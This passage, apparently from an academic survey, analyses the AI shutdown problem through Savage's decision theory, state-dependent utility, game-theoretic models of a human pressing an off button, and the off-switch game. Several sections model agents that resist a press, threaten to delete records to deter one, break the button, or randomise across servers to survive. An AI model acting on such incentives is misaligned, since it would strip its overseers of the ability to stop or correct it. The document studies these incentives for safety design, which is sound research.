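Choices in the chance-state model also do not distinguish how much an agent cares about a state from how likely it thinks that state is. Suppose one agent gives an early stop probability 0.9 and values a clip equally in both states. Another gives it probability 0.5 but values a clip nine times as much in a run that ends early as in a longer one. Both agents must choose between Allow, which yields 1 clip or 3, and Hurry, which yields 2 either way.

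- First agent: Allow is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and Hurry is worth 2.
- Second agent: Allow is worth 0.5 × 9 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, and Hurry is worth 0.5 × 9 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 10.

The second agent's figures are five times the first's, and would be for any other act. The two agents therefore make the same choices, so a designer who sees an agent hurry can't tell whether it expects to be stopped early or cares more about the clips it makes when it is stopped early.

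This works for any probabilities that give every state some chance. If p(s) is the agent's probability for a state and q(s) is any other, then

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

and the expression in brackets can be counted as part of the utility. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, observes that an observer could therefore credit everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms with the same beliefs, for example that all states are equally likely, and put every difference in their behaviour down to state-dependent utility.

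The two agents behave differently once they can affect whether the button is pressed. Stopping late gives the first agent 3 units of utility instead of 1, so it resists the press if resisting itself loses it no utility. The second agent gets 9 units from making one clip and stopping early but 3 from making three clips and stopping late, so it provokes the press.

### Mr. Smith's bets

The mathematician Robert Aumann raised the issue of state-dependent utility in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers Mr. Smith bets on the outcome to find out what he thinks her chances are, but money may not mean the same to him if she dies. The economist Jacques Drèze published the exchange in 1987 with his chapter *Decision theory with moral hazard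 and state-dependent preferences*.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In each, a dollar is worth one unit of utility if she lives.

- He enjoys everything half as much. If he thinks that she has an even chance, his bets suggest that he puts her survival at two in three.
- Nothing matters to him any more. He won't give up a cent for a prize that he collects only if she dies, so his bets suggest that he thinks her death impossible.
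- He renounces worldly things, and would rather have less money than more.
- He becomes cautious, and x dollars are worth only √x to him. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives than on her death, which has probability 0.5, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With $9 at stake he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9.

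Two of Savage's axioms are supposed to exclude such cases. The third reaction violates the axiom on state-independent tastes, because Mr. Smith ranks sums of money one way if his wife lives and the other way if she dies. The fourth violates the axiom of comparative probability, because which event he would rather bet on depends on the size of the prize. The first two reactions violate none of Savage's axioms. The axioms require the agent to have the same ranking of results and the same attitude to risk in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in one state by a half, or adding k to them, changes neither. Savage gets a unique probability from his axioms only by also assuming that utility is the same function in every state, which no pattern of choices between acts could confirm.

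An agent that has one goal if nobody presses the button and another if somebody does will often violate the axioms. Suppose it wants to make paperclips if nobody presses the button, and to leave as little running as possible if somebody does. Starting a second program that makes clips is then good in the first state and bad in the second, which violates the axiom that tastes don't depend on the state. If clips still have value after a press but with diminishing returns, the agent violates the axiom of comparative probability instead.

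A third agent of this kind breaks neither. It wants clips if nobody presses the button and is indifferent to everything if somebody does, so it makes exactly the same bets as an agent that is certain nobody will press. A designer would want to know which of the two they had, because the agent that is certain sees no point in using resources to prevent a press, while the indifferent one may use a lot of them to stay in the state where its clips count.

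### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann the way he had handled the bathing suit, by redescribing the consequences. On Savage's view, the consequences of Mr. Smith's choice are things like "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just sums of money, and Mr. Smith's tastes among them needn't vary with the state.

Baccelli has two objections. First, the new consequences create impossible acts, such as one that gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even in states where the operation fails. Second, if every consequence mentions the state it occurs in, no behaviour could count as state-dependent. Yet Savage offered his axioms as conditions that preferences might fail to meet, and insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

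Redescribing the paperclip agent's results in this way is the first step towards a consequence model. But as long as the agent's acts don't affect the button press, the redescription doesn't help an observer find out how much the agent minds being stopped. Whichever possible act the agent performs, it is stopped early in the early state and late in the late state, so every possible act still receives the same pk. An observer could learn the value of k only from the agent's preferences about impossible acts.

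### What influence reveals

Drèze had been working on a different solution since 1961. In one of his examples, an archer takes bets on whether he will hit a target. If a bet pays $100 for a miss, he can miss on purpose, so his willingness to take it is weak evidence of how good a shot he thinks he is. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a policy that pays too generously after a fire may make the owner careless about fire. Drèze's idea was that a person's influence over the outcome, which makes bets a poor measure of belief, can also help to reveal state-dependent utility.

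In Drèze's theory, the person chooses a bet and also a strategy that no observer sees. Each strategy gives the states different probabilities, and for each bet the person picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. Drèze derived this by weakening one of a standard set of axioms. When a coin toss decides which of two bets a person holds, the original axiom requires the person to be indifferent between tossing the coin before the state is known and tossing it afterwards. Drèze requires only that the person never strictly prefer the later toss.

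The paperclip example shows why someone with influence would want the coin tossed before they act. Suppose that resisting carries no penalty and that the toss decides whether the agent gets 100 extra clips for stopping early or for stopping late. If the agent sees the coin first, it can allow shutdown when the extra clips are for stopping early and resist when they are for stopping late. Its expected totals are then 91.2 and 92.8, which average 92. If the coin is tossed after the agent acts, the extra clips add 50 to its expected total whatever it does, and the most it can expect is 52.8.

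An observer can also work out k when the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent gets b extra clips if it stops early, and can choose between Allow and free resistance. Allow is worth 1.2 + 0.9(k + b) and Resist is worth 2.8 + 0.1(k + b), so the agent switches from resisting to allowing when k + b passes 2. If it switches at b = 1.5, then k is 0.5. An observer who can't see the agent's actions can still detect the switch from its bets, because an extra clip in the early state is worth as much to the agent as a tenth of a clip in both states before the switch, and nine-tenths after it.

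The multiplier shows up for a similar reason. Suppose an observer tries to reinterpret the agent by multiplying its probability of an early stop by m and its probability of a late stop by n, and dividing the utilities in those states by the same numbers. The products don't change. But the new probabilities must still add up to 1, and they must do so for both actions:

0.9m + 0.1n = 1 and 0.1m + 0.9n = 1

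The only solution is m = n = 1, so the original probabilities are unchanged. If the agent could only allow, only the first equation would apply. Then m = 5/9 and n = 5 would be a solution, and would turn the agent that assigns probability 0.9 to stopping early into the one that assigns it 0.5.

With more states, the agent needs more ways to influence them. Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that choices determine the available probabilities completely if the set of those probabilities is "full-dimensional", and only partly otherwise. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a version for finitely many options, where it is enough that the agent can bring about as many probability distributions as there are states, none of them a weighted combination of the others. The proof also assumes that utility depends on the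 state in the same way for every act. Without that assumption, the multiplier reappears separately for each act.

### A bettor who can influence the event

Drèze's framework takes some probabilities as given, while Savage's doesn't. Many decision theorists think Savage's framework cannot deal with moral hazard at all. Joyce writes that it makes sense only under act-state independence, and Peter Wakker imposes much the same condition in his textbook on prospect theory. Baccelli disputes this view in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

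The bettor in the paper is a manager who bets on promotions. She decides whether her own employee is promoted, so she can give that event any probability from 0 to 1. She can move the probability that a colleague's employee is promoted between 1/4 and 3/4 by recommending the employee or advising against them. A manager she doesn't know decides a third promotion, and she gives it a probability of 1/2. An observer wants to learn her beliefs but sees only her bets, not what she does to influence the promotions. Savage's acts are the bets in this model, whereas in the chance-state model of the paperclip agent they were Allow and Resist themselves.

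Baccelli assumes that money has the same utility to her in every state and that using her influence costs her nothing. If Π is the set of probability functions that she can bring about, the value of a bet f is its expected utility under the best of them:

v(f) = max over π in Π of Σₛ π(s) · u(f(s))

The axiom of comparative probability holds because the agent prefers to bet on whichever event it can make more likely, whatever the size of the prize. But the numbers behind this ranking need not be probabilities. If the paperclip agent loses nothing by resisting, it can raise the probability of either an early stop or a late one to 0.9, and these two values sum to more than 1.

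The manager can violate the axiom on state-independent tastes only by being indifferent between two sums where the axiom requires a preference, never by preferring the smaller one. Suppose that a bet pays her $100 if her own employee is not promoted. She will withhold the promotion and collect the $100, so she doesn't care whether the bet would have paid $50 or nothing if she had promoted the employee.

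The sure-thing principle usually fails. Suppose the manager must choose between bets f and g. If the stranger's employee is promoted, f pays $50 if she promotes her own employee and nothing if she doesn't, while g pays the reverse. If the stranger's employee is not promoted, both bets pay $40 if she promotes her own and $30 if she doesn't. She takes f and promotes, for an even chance of $50 or $40, since the best she can get from g is an even chance of $50 or $30. If the shared payments are instead $10 if she promotes and $100 if she doesn't, she takes g and withholds the promotion, for an even chance of $50 or $100. Her choice of bet reverses, even though only the payments common to both bets have changed, because those payments affect whether she wants to promote her employee.

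So the manager does not fit Savage's expected utility model, but Baccelli's first conclusion is that she still fits Savage's framework of states, consequences and acts. The formula for v is the mirror image of a well-known model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a cautious person judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. Shiri Alon and Schmeidler had already given that model axioms that refer only to preferences between Savage's acts, and Baccelli reverses the one about hedging. The cautious person likes to hedge by averaging two equally good bets state by state. The manager never gains from doing so and sometimes loses, because a hedged bet gives her less to aim for.

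Baccelli's conclusion is about what an observer can model. It doesn't address how someone with influence ought to choose, which is mostly what Joyce and Wakker were asking. The same formula also describes an optimist who has no influence, is unsure which probability in Π is correct, and judges each bet by the most favourable one. Bets alone therefore can't show whether an agent can influence the shutdown button or is only optimistic about whether it will be pressed.

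The formula and the good behaviour of comparative probability both depend on the agent losing no utility by exerting influence. In an appendix, Baccelli subtracts up to 20 units of utility from the manager for promoting her employee, in proportion to the probability she gives the promotion. She then bets on that promotion over the stranger's if the prize is $100 against nothing, since 80 is more than 50. If the prize is $50 against $40, she bets on the stranger's instead, for an average of $45. When the loss of utility varies with the bet, the agent's choices can even fail to reveal any influence. *Expected Utility in 3D* constructs cases in which a person raises the probability of the better results but loses exactly as much utility as she gains, so that all of Savage's axioms hold. An agent could therefore satisfy all the axioms and still influence whether the button is pressed.

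Baccelli's second conclusion is that influence does not generally solve the problem of state-dependent utility, even for someone who can affect the probability of every state. The counterexample has three states, and the first and third are equally likely whatever the agent does. For shutdown, the first could be a press by the day-shift operator, the second no press, and the third a press by the night-shift operator. The agent can make a press more or less likely but can't change who does it. Its bets are consistent with it considering the two operators equally likely to press and valuing clips equally in all three states. They are just as consistent with it thinking the night shift three times as likely to press as the day shift, and valuing clips three times as much when the day shift does it. Drèze and Rustichini had written elsewhere that influence over every state was enough, but the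 example shows that the agent also needs ways of influencing the states separately.

Baccelli also raises a more philosophical objection. Even if the bets single out one set Π, each probability in it describes what the person expects if she uses her influence in a certain way. Mrs. Smith wants to know her chances, not what her husband thinks he could make them, so Baccelli holds that Drèze has replaced one identification problem with another. The objection has less force for a designer worried about manipulation, because the designer needs to know how likely the agent thinks a press would be if it resisted, provoked one or did neither, and how much it minds being stopped.

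## The shutdown decision as a move by another player

When an act would affect a state, Savage tells the modeller to choose different states. For the paperclip agent, the modeller can replace "stopped early" and "stopped late" with descriptions of how the human would respond to each act. This gives four states, because the human might stop the agent early or late if it allows shutdown, and early or late if it resists.

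| How the human would respond | Clips from Allow | Clips from Resist | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to both | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Early only if the agent allows | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Early only if the agent resists | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Late to both | 3 | 2 | 0.09 |

The probabilities come from Thornley's figures, on the assumption that the two responses are independent. The second row, for example, is the 0.9 chance of an early stop after Allow times the 0.9 chance of a late stop after Resist. Savage's formula now gives the right totals:

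U(Allow) = 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 + 0.09 × 3 = 1.2

U(Resist) = 0.09 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.09 × 2 = 1.8

Act-state independence holds again, because the agent's choice determines which of the human's two responses happens but doesn't change how the human was disposed to respond.

The dominance argument for Allow also fails, because Resist does better in the second row, where resisting works. The one clip the agent gains there is its only incentive to interfere with the press. Resisting loses it one clip in the first and last rows and three in the third, so the expected gain is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.03 − 0.09 = 0.6 clips.

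The apparent violations of Savage's axioms also disappear. With only two states, an act that wastes a clip without affecting the button looked identical to Resist. If the human responds to that act as they would to Allow, it yields 0, 0, 2 and 2 clips in the four rows, while Resist yields 0, 2, 0 and 2. They are now different acts, so the agent can value them at 0.2 and 1.8 without contradiction.

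The responses needn't be independent. If x is the probability of "early to both", the other three rows have probabilities 0.9 − x, 0.1 − x and x. The expected totals are 1.2 and 1.8 for any x from 0 to 0.1. So the agent's choice between Allow and Resist depends on how likely each response is, but not on how the two are related.

Game theorists would call the four rows the human's strategies. A strategy is a player's full plan for responding to each move the other player might make.

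### States built out of acts

The same construction works for any decision. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, traces it to work by Schmeidler and Wakker in 1987 and by Karni and Schmeidler in 1991. The construction starts with acts and defines a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every act. With two acts and four possible results (0, 1, 2 or 3 clips), there are 16 such functions. Twelve contradict the set-up, for instance by assigning 0 clips to Allow, and the other four are the rows of the table.

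The number of states doubles with each act added. If the agent could also try to talk the human out of pressing, each state would have to include the human's response to that, and the table would have eight rows. With ten acts, it would have 1,024. An incentive to manipulate the human also shows up in the table only if the modeller has thought to list the manipulative act.

A more basic difficulty is that Savage's agent must also rank impossible acts. Four states and four results give 256 acts. One of them yields 3 clips in the state where the human would stop the agent early whatever it did, although the agent needs a second step to make 3 clips. Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls such acts incoherent. He considers three ways of dealing with them and finds that each limits what we can infer about an agent's beliefs from its choices.

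*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a related trade-off. Theories of choice get much of their power from states that settle everything, but the preferences those theories describe may then be impossible to observe. A "contingency", as the paper uses the term, can leave some things unsettled, but preferences over functions from contingencies to outcomes are observable at least in principle. Except in simple cases, the modeller has to give up one of these advantages.

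The shutdown example is not one of the simple cases, because the agent either allows shutdown or resists it, and the human responds only to the option the agent chose. If the agent resists and stops late, either the second or the fourth row could describe the human, and nobody could settle a bet on which. People could settle a bet on whether the agent stops early, but the agent can influence the outcome.

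### What the human wants and knows

When the model simply lists the human's four possible responses, the agent can assign them any probabilities that add up to 1. In the table, the agent gives probability 0.81 to a human who would switch off a cooperative agent but leave a resisting one running. This would be odd behaviour, but Savage's theory doesn't require the modeller to explain it. In a game, the agent's probabilities have to fit a human who acts on their own aims and information.

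Suppose a second step would harm the human. The human knows by how much, but the agent thinks the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Pressing the button also harms the human, by 1 if the agent allows it and by 9 if the agent resists, perhaps because a resisting agent has tied itself to other systems that would have to be shut down with it. The human presses if the second step would do more harm than pressing. The probability of a press is then 0.9 after Allow and 0.1 after Resist, as in Thornley's example.

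But the responses are no longer independent. A human who faces harm above 9 presses either way (probability 0.1), one who faces harm between 1 and 9 presses only if the agent allows it (0.8), and one who faces harm below 1 never presses (0.1). The remaining row, pressing only if the agent resists, has probability 0 because nobody with these aims would do that.

This way of treating the human as one of many possible "types" comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes his Bayesian equilibrium as one in which the players' beliefs about each other are consistent, as though chance had drawn each player from a population with commonly known proportions of types.

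The extra detail also shows a designer what to change, which the four probabilities alone would not. Resisting is still better for the agent only if it cuts the probability of a press by more than 0.5. If the designer can lower the cost of pressing against resistance from 9 to below 6, the probability of a press after Resist rises above 0.4, and allowing becomes better for the agent.

The incentive to resist also depends on how far the two sides' aims conflict. If the human wants clips as much as the agent does, and pressing brings no other benefit, the human never presses, so the agent allows and makes 3 clips. If the human wants as few clips as possible and loses nothing by pressing, their aims are strictly opposed and the human presses whatever the agent does. The agent still allows, because it makes 1 clip by allowing and none by resisting. It resists only when their aims are partly opposed,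 because resisting can't change the human's decision in the other two cases.

### Order of moves, commitment and threats

So far the human has moved second, after seeing what the agent did. If the human decides first, or without knowing what the agent does, they can't respond differently to Allow and Resist. Only "early to both" and "late to both" are left, so the table has the same two columns as in the chance-state model, as long as the agent can't block a press.

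When the human does move second, the agent has to predict the response. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that each player should treat a finite game in which everyone sees every move as a one-player decision problem. At each move, the player assigns probabilities to all later choices, then works backward from the end of the game to find the best option. The paperclip agent calculates 1.2 and 1.8 this way. Rosenthal contrasts this method with the usual approach of looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

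Some threats fail when the agent reasons backward from the human's final choice. A human who faces a harm of 5 would like the agent to believe they will press the button even if it resists, because it would then allow shutdown. But if the agent resists anyway, the human would lose 9 by pressing and only 5 by backing down, so an agent that knows these figures expects them to back down. The threat works if the human can commit to it in advance, for instance by installing a cut-off that triggers automatically when the agent tampers with anything. The human could also get the agent to allow shutdown by promising to leave it running if it does, but they would then give up the use of the button.

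Reputation might take the place of commitment. Suppose the same human deals with a series of agents, each of which sees what happened to the earlier ones. If the first agent resists, pressing on leaves the human 4 worse off than backing down. But each later agent that allows shutdown as a result leaves the human 4 better off, because pressing lowers their payoff by 1 and avoids a harm of 5. The human therefore gains overall if pressing the first agent deters at least two later ones from resisting.

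However, when the last agent resists, the human has nobody left to deter and would back down, and the last agent knows this. Pressing against the second-to-last agent therefore wouldn't deter the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first. This is the chain-store paradox in Rosenthal's title, usually illustrated by a shop that fights off competitors in one town after another. On Rosenthal's approach, an agent can assign its own probability to the human pressing later, and it might reasonably raise that probability after seeing the human press even when doing so left the human worse off.

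An agent can make threats too. The cost of 9 might come from the agent's threat to delete valuable records if anyone stops it. Deleting them would make no paperclips, so a human who understands the agent's goal has no reason to believe the threat unless the agent has already automated the deletion, which may be easy for a program to do.

### Assuming the worst

An agent that has no idea how the human will respond might not use probabilities. It could instead choose the act whose worst result is best, a rule game theorists call maxmin. The worst result of Allow is 1 clip and the worst result of Resist is 0, so this agent allows shutdown.

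Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, show exactly where worst-case choice departs from expected utility. In their framework, other players' strategies can serve as states, and the agent ranks "mixed actions", in which a random device picks what it does. Both rules satisfy these conditions:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
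- The agent ranks lotteries with known odds by expected utility.
- If one mixed action is at least as good as another in every state, the agent ranks it at least as high.
- The ranking is continuous, so that small changes in the odds don't cause sudden jumps.

Adding the independence axiom for mixed actions gives expected utility, while adding an axiom called extreme caution instead gives worst-case choice. An extremely cautious agent prefers a lottery with known odds to any mixed action that does worse in even one state. It would choose an even chance of one clip or none over Resist, even though Resist yields nothing only if the human stops it early.

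A worst-case agent can prefer randomising between two acts to doing either one. Suppose an agent can run on either of two servers and the human will switch off one of them. If the agent picks a server, the human might switch off that one, but if it tosses a coin, it has an even chance of surviving whichever server the human switches off. A worst-case agent is therefore indifferent between the servers but strictly prefers the coin, which violates independence. An agent that maximises expected utility never gains from the coin, because a mixture of two acts can't have a higher expected utility than the better of them.

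Worst-case choice makes most sense when the two sides' aims are strictly opposed, since the human is then trying to bring about the agent's worst result. Against anyone else it is needlessly pessimistic, and it can be unsafe. Suppose the paperclip agent can permanently break the button, but then makes 2 clips instead of 3, whatever the human wants. A worst-case agent breaks the button even if there is only a 1% chance that anyone would have pressed it, because it would make only 1 clip if someone did. At those odds, an agent that maximises expected clips leaves the button alone, since allowing shutdown gives it an expected 2.98 clips.

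### Whether Savage's axioms apply to an opponent

Treating the human's strategies as states assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to a person's choices as it does to the weather. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, defend a strong version of this view. They think a player should form probabilities for what the others will do, by whatever means, and then maximise expected utility. They would drop equilibrium concepts and look to cognitive psychology for the probabilities. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* makes the more modest claim that decision analysis can deal with strategic interaction in many settings.

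In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1982) replied that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational. In the example with harms and costs, an agent that follows Kadane and Larkey can give probability 0.01 to a human who presses only if the agent resists, whereas an agent that follows Harsanyi would rule that human out if it knew the costs.

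Both sides of that exchange allow a player to assign probabilities to an opponent's strategies. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, questions whether Savage's axioms can justify those probabilities. He finds that two of the less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory, and he attributes the conflict to Savage's framework of states and acts. In Savage's theory, a preference is a choice between just two options. The state of nature doesn't depend on which options the agent has, but a human opponent may respond to changes in the options or the payoffs.

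The paperclip agent illustrates the problem with ordering. Suppose it can either allow shutdown or hurry, and hurrying yields 2 clips whatever happens. The human decides in advance whether to press the button, and leaves agents running if they can't resist. The agent therefore expects to stop late and chooses Allow, for 3 clips instead of 2. Then it finds a way to resist that would defeat a press nine times in ten. The human learns of this and decides to stop it early. Allow is now worth 1 clip, Resist 1.8 and Hurry 2, so the agent hurries. Its choice between Allow and Hurry has reversed because of an option it doesn't take, which would never happen to an agent with a single fixed ranking of acts.

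The agent's preferences among results are the same and only its beliefs about the human have changed, but the agent's choices were supposed to reveal those beliefs. *States and Eventualities*, an earlier version of the paper by Gilboa and colleagues, argues that Savage's theory implicitly requires states to be independent of the process by which people observe preferences. A human who reacts to the agent's options breaks that requirement. In *Decisions in games* (1997), Mariotti argues that other foundations for game theory are at least as convincing as the Bayesian one.

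Aumann and Drèze, who had earlier disagreed with Savage's handling of state-dependent utility, address this problem in *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2005). The usual way to measure a player's probability for an opponent's strategy is to offer a prize that depends on that strategy, but offering the prize changes the game. In one of their examples, two players each choose between two options. They each get 7 if both choose the second, 1 if both choose the first, and nothing if they choose differently, so one would expect both to choose the second.

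Suppose that each player also gets a bonus of 8 if the other chooses the first option. Players can't affect their own bonus, but it changes which outcome is best for both. They now get 9 each if both choose the first option and 7 each if both choose the second. A player who chooses the second option gets at least 7, while one who chooses the first risks getting nothing. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects the second option in the original game and the first in the new one.

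Aumann and Drèze argue that keeping the bet secret doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent either thinks the bet might exist, which already changes the game, or knows that it doesn't, in which case there is no bet. But Siniscalchi (2018) argues that suitable side bets can test players' beliefs in games that unfold over time, given a particular account of rational play.

Aumann and Drèze's own solution uses only strategies that the player has. The player ranks lotteries in which each prize is either a fixed result or a turn at playing the game with a given strategy. The paperclip agent, for instance, would be indifferent between playing Resist and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of 2 clips and a 0.1 chance of none. Their theorem assumes that the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the player prefers one lottery to another if it does better whatever the opponent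 does. Under these assumptions, the player ranks the lotteries by expected utility, using some probability distribution over the opponent's strategies.

That distribution need not be unique, but every distribution that fits the ranking gives each lottery the same expected utility. The paperclip agent's four probabilities are an example. Its ranking fixes the expected utility of Allow at 1.2 and of Resist at 1.8, but x can be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. An observer could therefore conclude only that the agent puts the chance that resisting would save it from an early stop between 0.8 and 0.9.

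The theorem takes the player's preferences among strategies as given. Restricting a player to two strategies to see which one they choose would change the game again, and Aumann and Drèze admit they have no fully satisfactory answer. They point out that physicists don't observe mass or energy directly either, and think it is enough for the theory to have observable implications somewhere.

Battigalli and colleagues also do without most of Savage's imaginary acts. Their agent must be able to imagine getting each result for certain and tossing a coin between options, but neither has to be available to it. They remark that tossing a coin to decide where to break Savage's sixth egg is easier to imagine than an act that yields a six-egg omelet only if the egg is rotten. The paperclip agent's basic options are Allow, Resist and four sure results, instead of 256 acts. These are enough for an expected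 utility formula, but a unique probability for each of the human's strategies would require the agent to consider all 88 possible bets on them.

Both solutions keep ordering and dominance but apply them within a single game, where the agent's beliefs about the human stay fixed. A developer who removes an agent's means of resistance before testing it, or promises it a reward for being stopped, has changed the game. The agent's choices in the test may then reflect different expectations about the human than it will have in use.

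## What the off-switch games show

The paperclip agent wants clips regardless of what the human wants, so the human's reasons for pressing the button matter to it only for predicting a press. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. A press is evidence that the robot's plan was bad, which gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch.

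### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering one action, a, which would be worth U_a to the human. The human knows U_a but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch, and do a at once.
- Wait: propose a and leave the switch working. The human then either presses it or lets the robot proceed.
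- Switch itself off.

Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Human presses | Human lets the robot proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting resembles the paperclip agent's Allow, and acting resembles Resist, except that here resistance always works and costs nothing.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human lets a waiting robot proceed when the action is worth U_a. The robot's incentive to wait is

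Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The first term is the expected payoff of waiting. The second is the highest expected payoff the robot can get alone, by acting if the expected value of U_a is positive and switching itself off otherwise.

A rational human lets the robot proceed if U_a is at least 0 and presses the off switch if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot assigns some probability to U_a being positive and some to it being negative. This is because waiting yields U_a when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. For every value of U_a, that is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off. This dominance argument is sound because nothing the robot does changes U_a.

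Suppose U_a is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So Δ is 4, the expected loss that the human prevents by pressing the off switch.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If it is certain, Δ is 0 and acting and waiting are worth the same.

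### Replacing the human with a chance event

A random device could instead replace the human, letting a waiting robot proceed with probability 0.6 whatever U_a is. A press is as likely as before, because the rational human also lets the robot proceed 60% of the time. But waiting is now worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 from acting, so the robot disables its switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that, if it waits, proceeds with a fixed probability p. Waiting is then worth p · E[U_a], which can't be more than the larger of E[U_a] and 0, so the robot may be indifferent to waiting but never strictly prefers it.

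The difference between 6 and 1.2 is the covariance between the human's decision and U_a, a measure of how far the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones. For a robot that would otherwise act,

Δ = Cov(π(U_a), U_a) − E[U_a] × (probability of a press)

With the rational human this is 4.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 4, and with the random device it is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The second term, 0.8 in both cases, is what the robot would lose if the press were unrelated to its plans.

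A modeller could treat the press as a state in Savage's sense by pairing it with the value of the action, much as the human's strategies could serve as states. The pairs "good, proceeds", "good, pressed", "bad, proceeds" and "bad, pressed" have probabilities 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4 with the rational human, and 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 with the device. So the incentive to wait depends on whether the model links the press to the reasons for it, an idea that Thorstad also uses, and not on whether the human is called a player. In a game, the human's aims and knowledge supply that link.

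### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes press when they shouldn't, or fail to press when they should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot proceed with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U_a/β))

The human is almost perfectly rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. For any β in between, the human is most likely to make a mistake when little is at stake.

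In the example, the action is 10 better or 10 worse than doing nothing, so the human decides correctly with the same probability q in both cases. Waiting is worth 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4. This exceeds 2, the expected value of acting without waiting, if q is above 0.6, which means β is below about 24.7. The robot's best guess, that the action is good, is also right with probability 0.6, so the robot defers only if the human is a better judge than it is.

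For a robot whose beliefs about U_a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to let the robot proceed as U_a rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait, and erratic human behaviour weakens it. The paper's example of a robot that should not wait is a car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

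Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make robots as uncertain as possible, using a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy estimate of the customer's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the quality of that estimate. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in value grew with the number of actions it had to choose among.

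Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic because it treats the human as irrational. In their version, Nature moves first, choosing U_a and then the human's type, and the robot sees neither choice. One type has the same payoffs as the robot, while the other has exactly opposite payoffs and so always makes the wrong decision. They represent a human who errs 30% of the time as a rational player with a 30% chance of being the second type.

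The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. The beliefs needn't follow a normal distribution, and the human may be better at one kind of decision than the other. Suppose, in the running example, that the human stops 30% of good actions and only 40% of bad ones. Stopping good actions loses 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 on average, and stopping bad ones saves 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, so the robot acts without asking.

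*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises this version as artificial, since people don't try to minimise their own utility. With only two options, though, a person who picks the worse one 30% of the time behaves the same whether or not they are trying to minimise their utility, so the calculation still holds. The paper's second objection is that the robot never learns about the human's preferences, so it proposes a signalling game in which the human reports preferences and the robot learns from them. If the human has limited abilities, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about their utility, rather than relying on a single best estimate. The paper also finds that people can appear to make mistakes without being careless. Someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose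 differently on different days, which will look irrational to the robot.

### Costly questions, later rounds and other evidence

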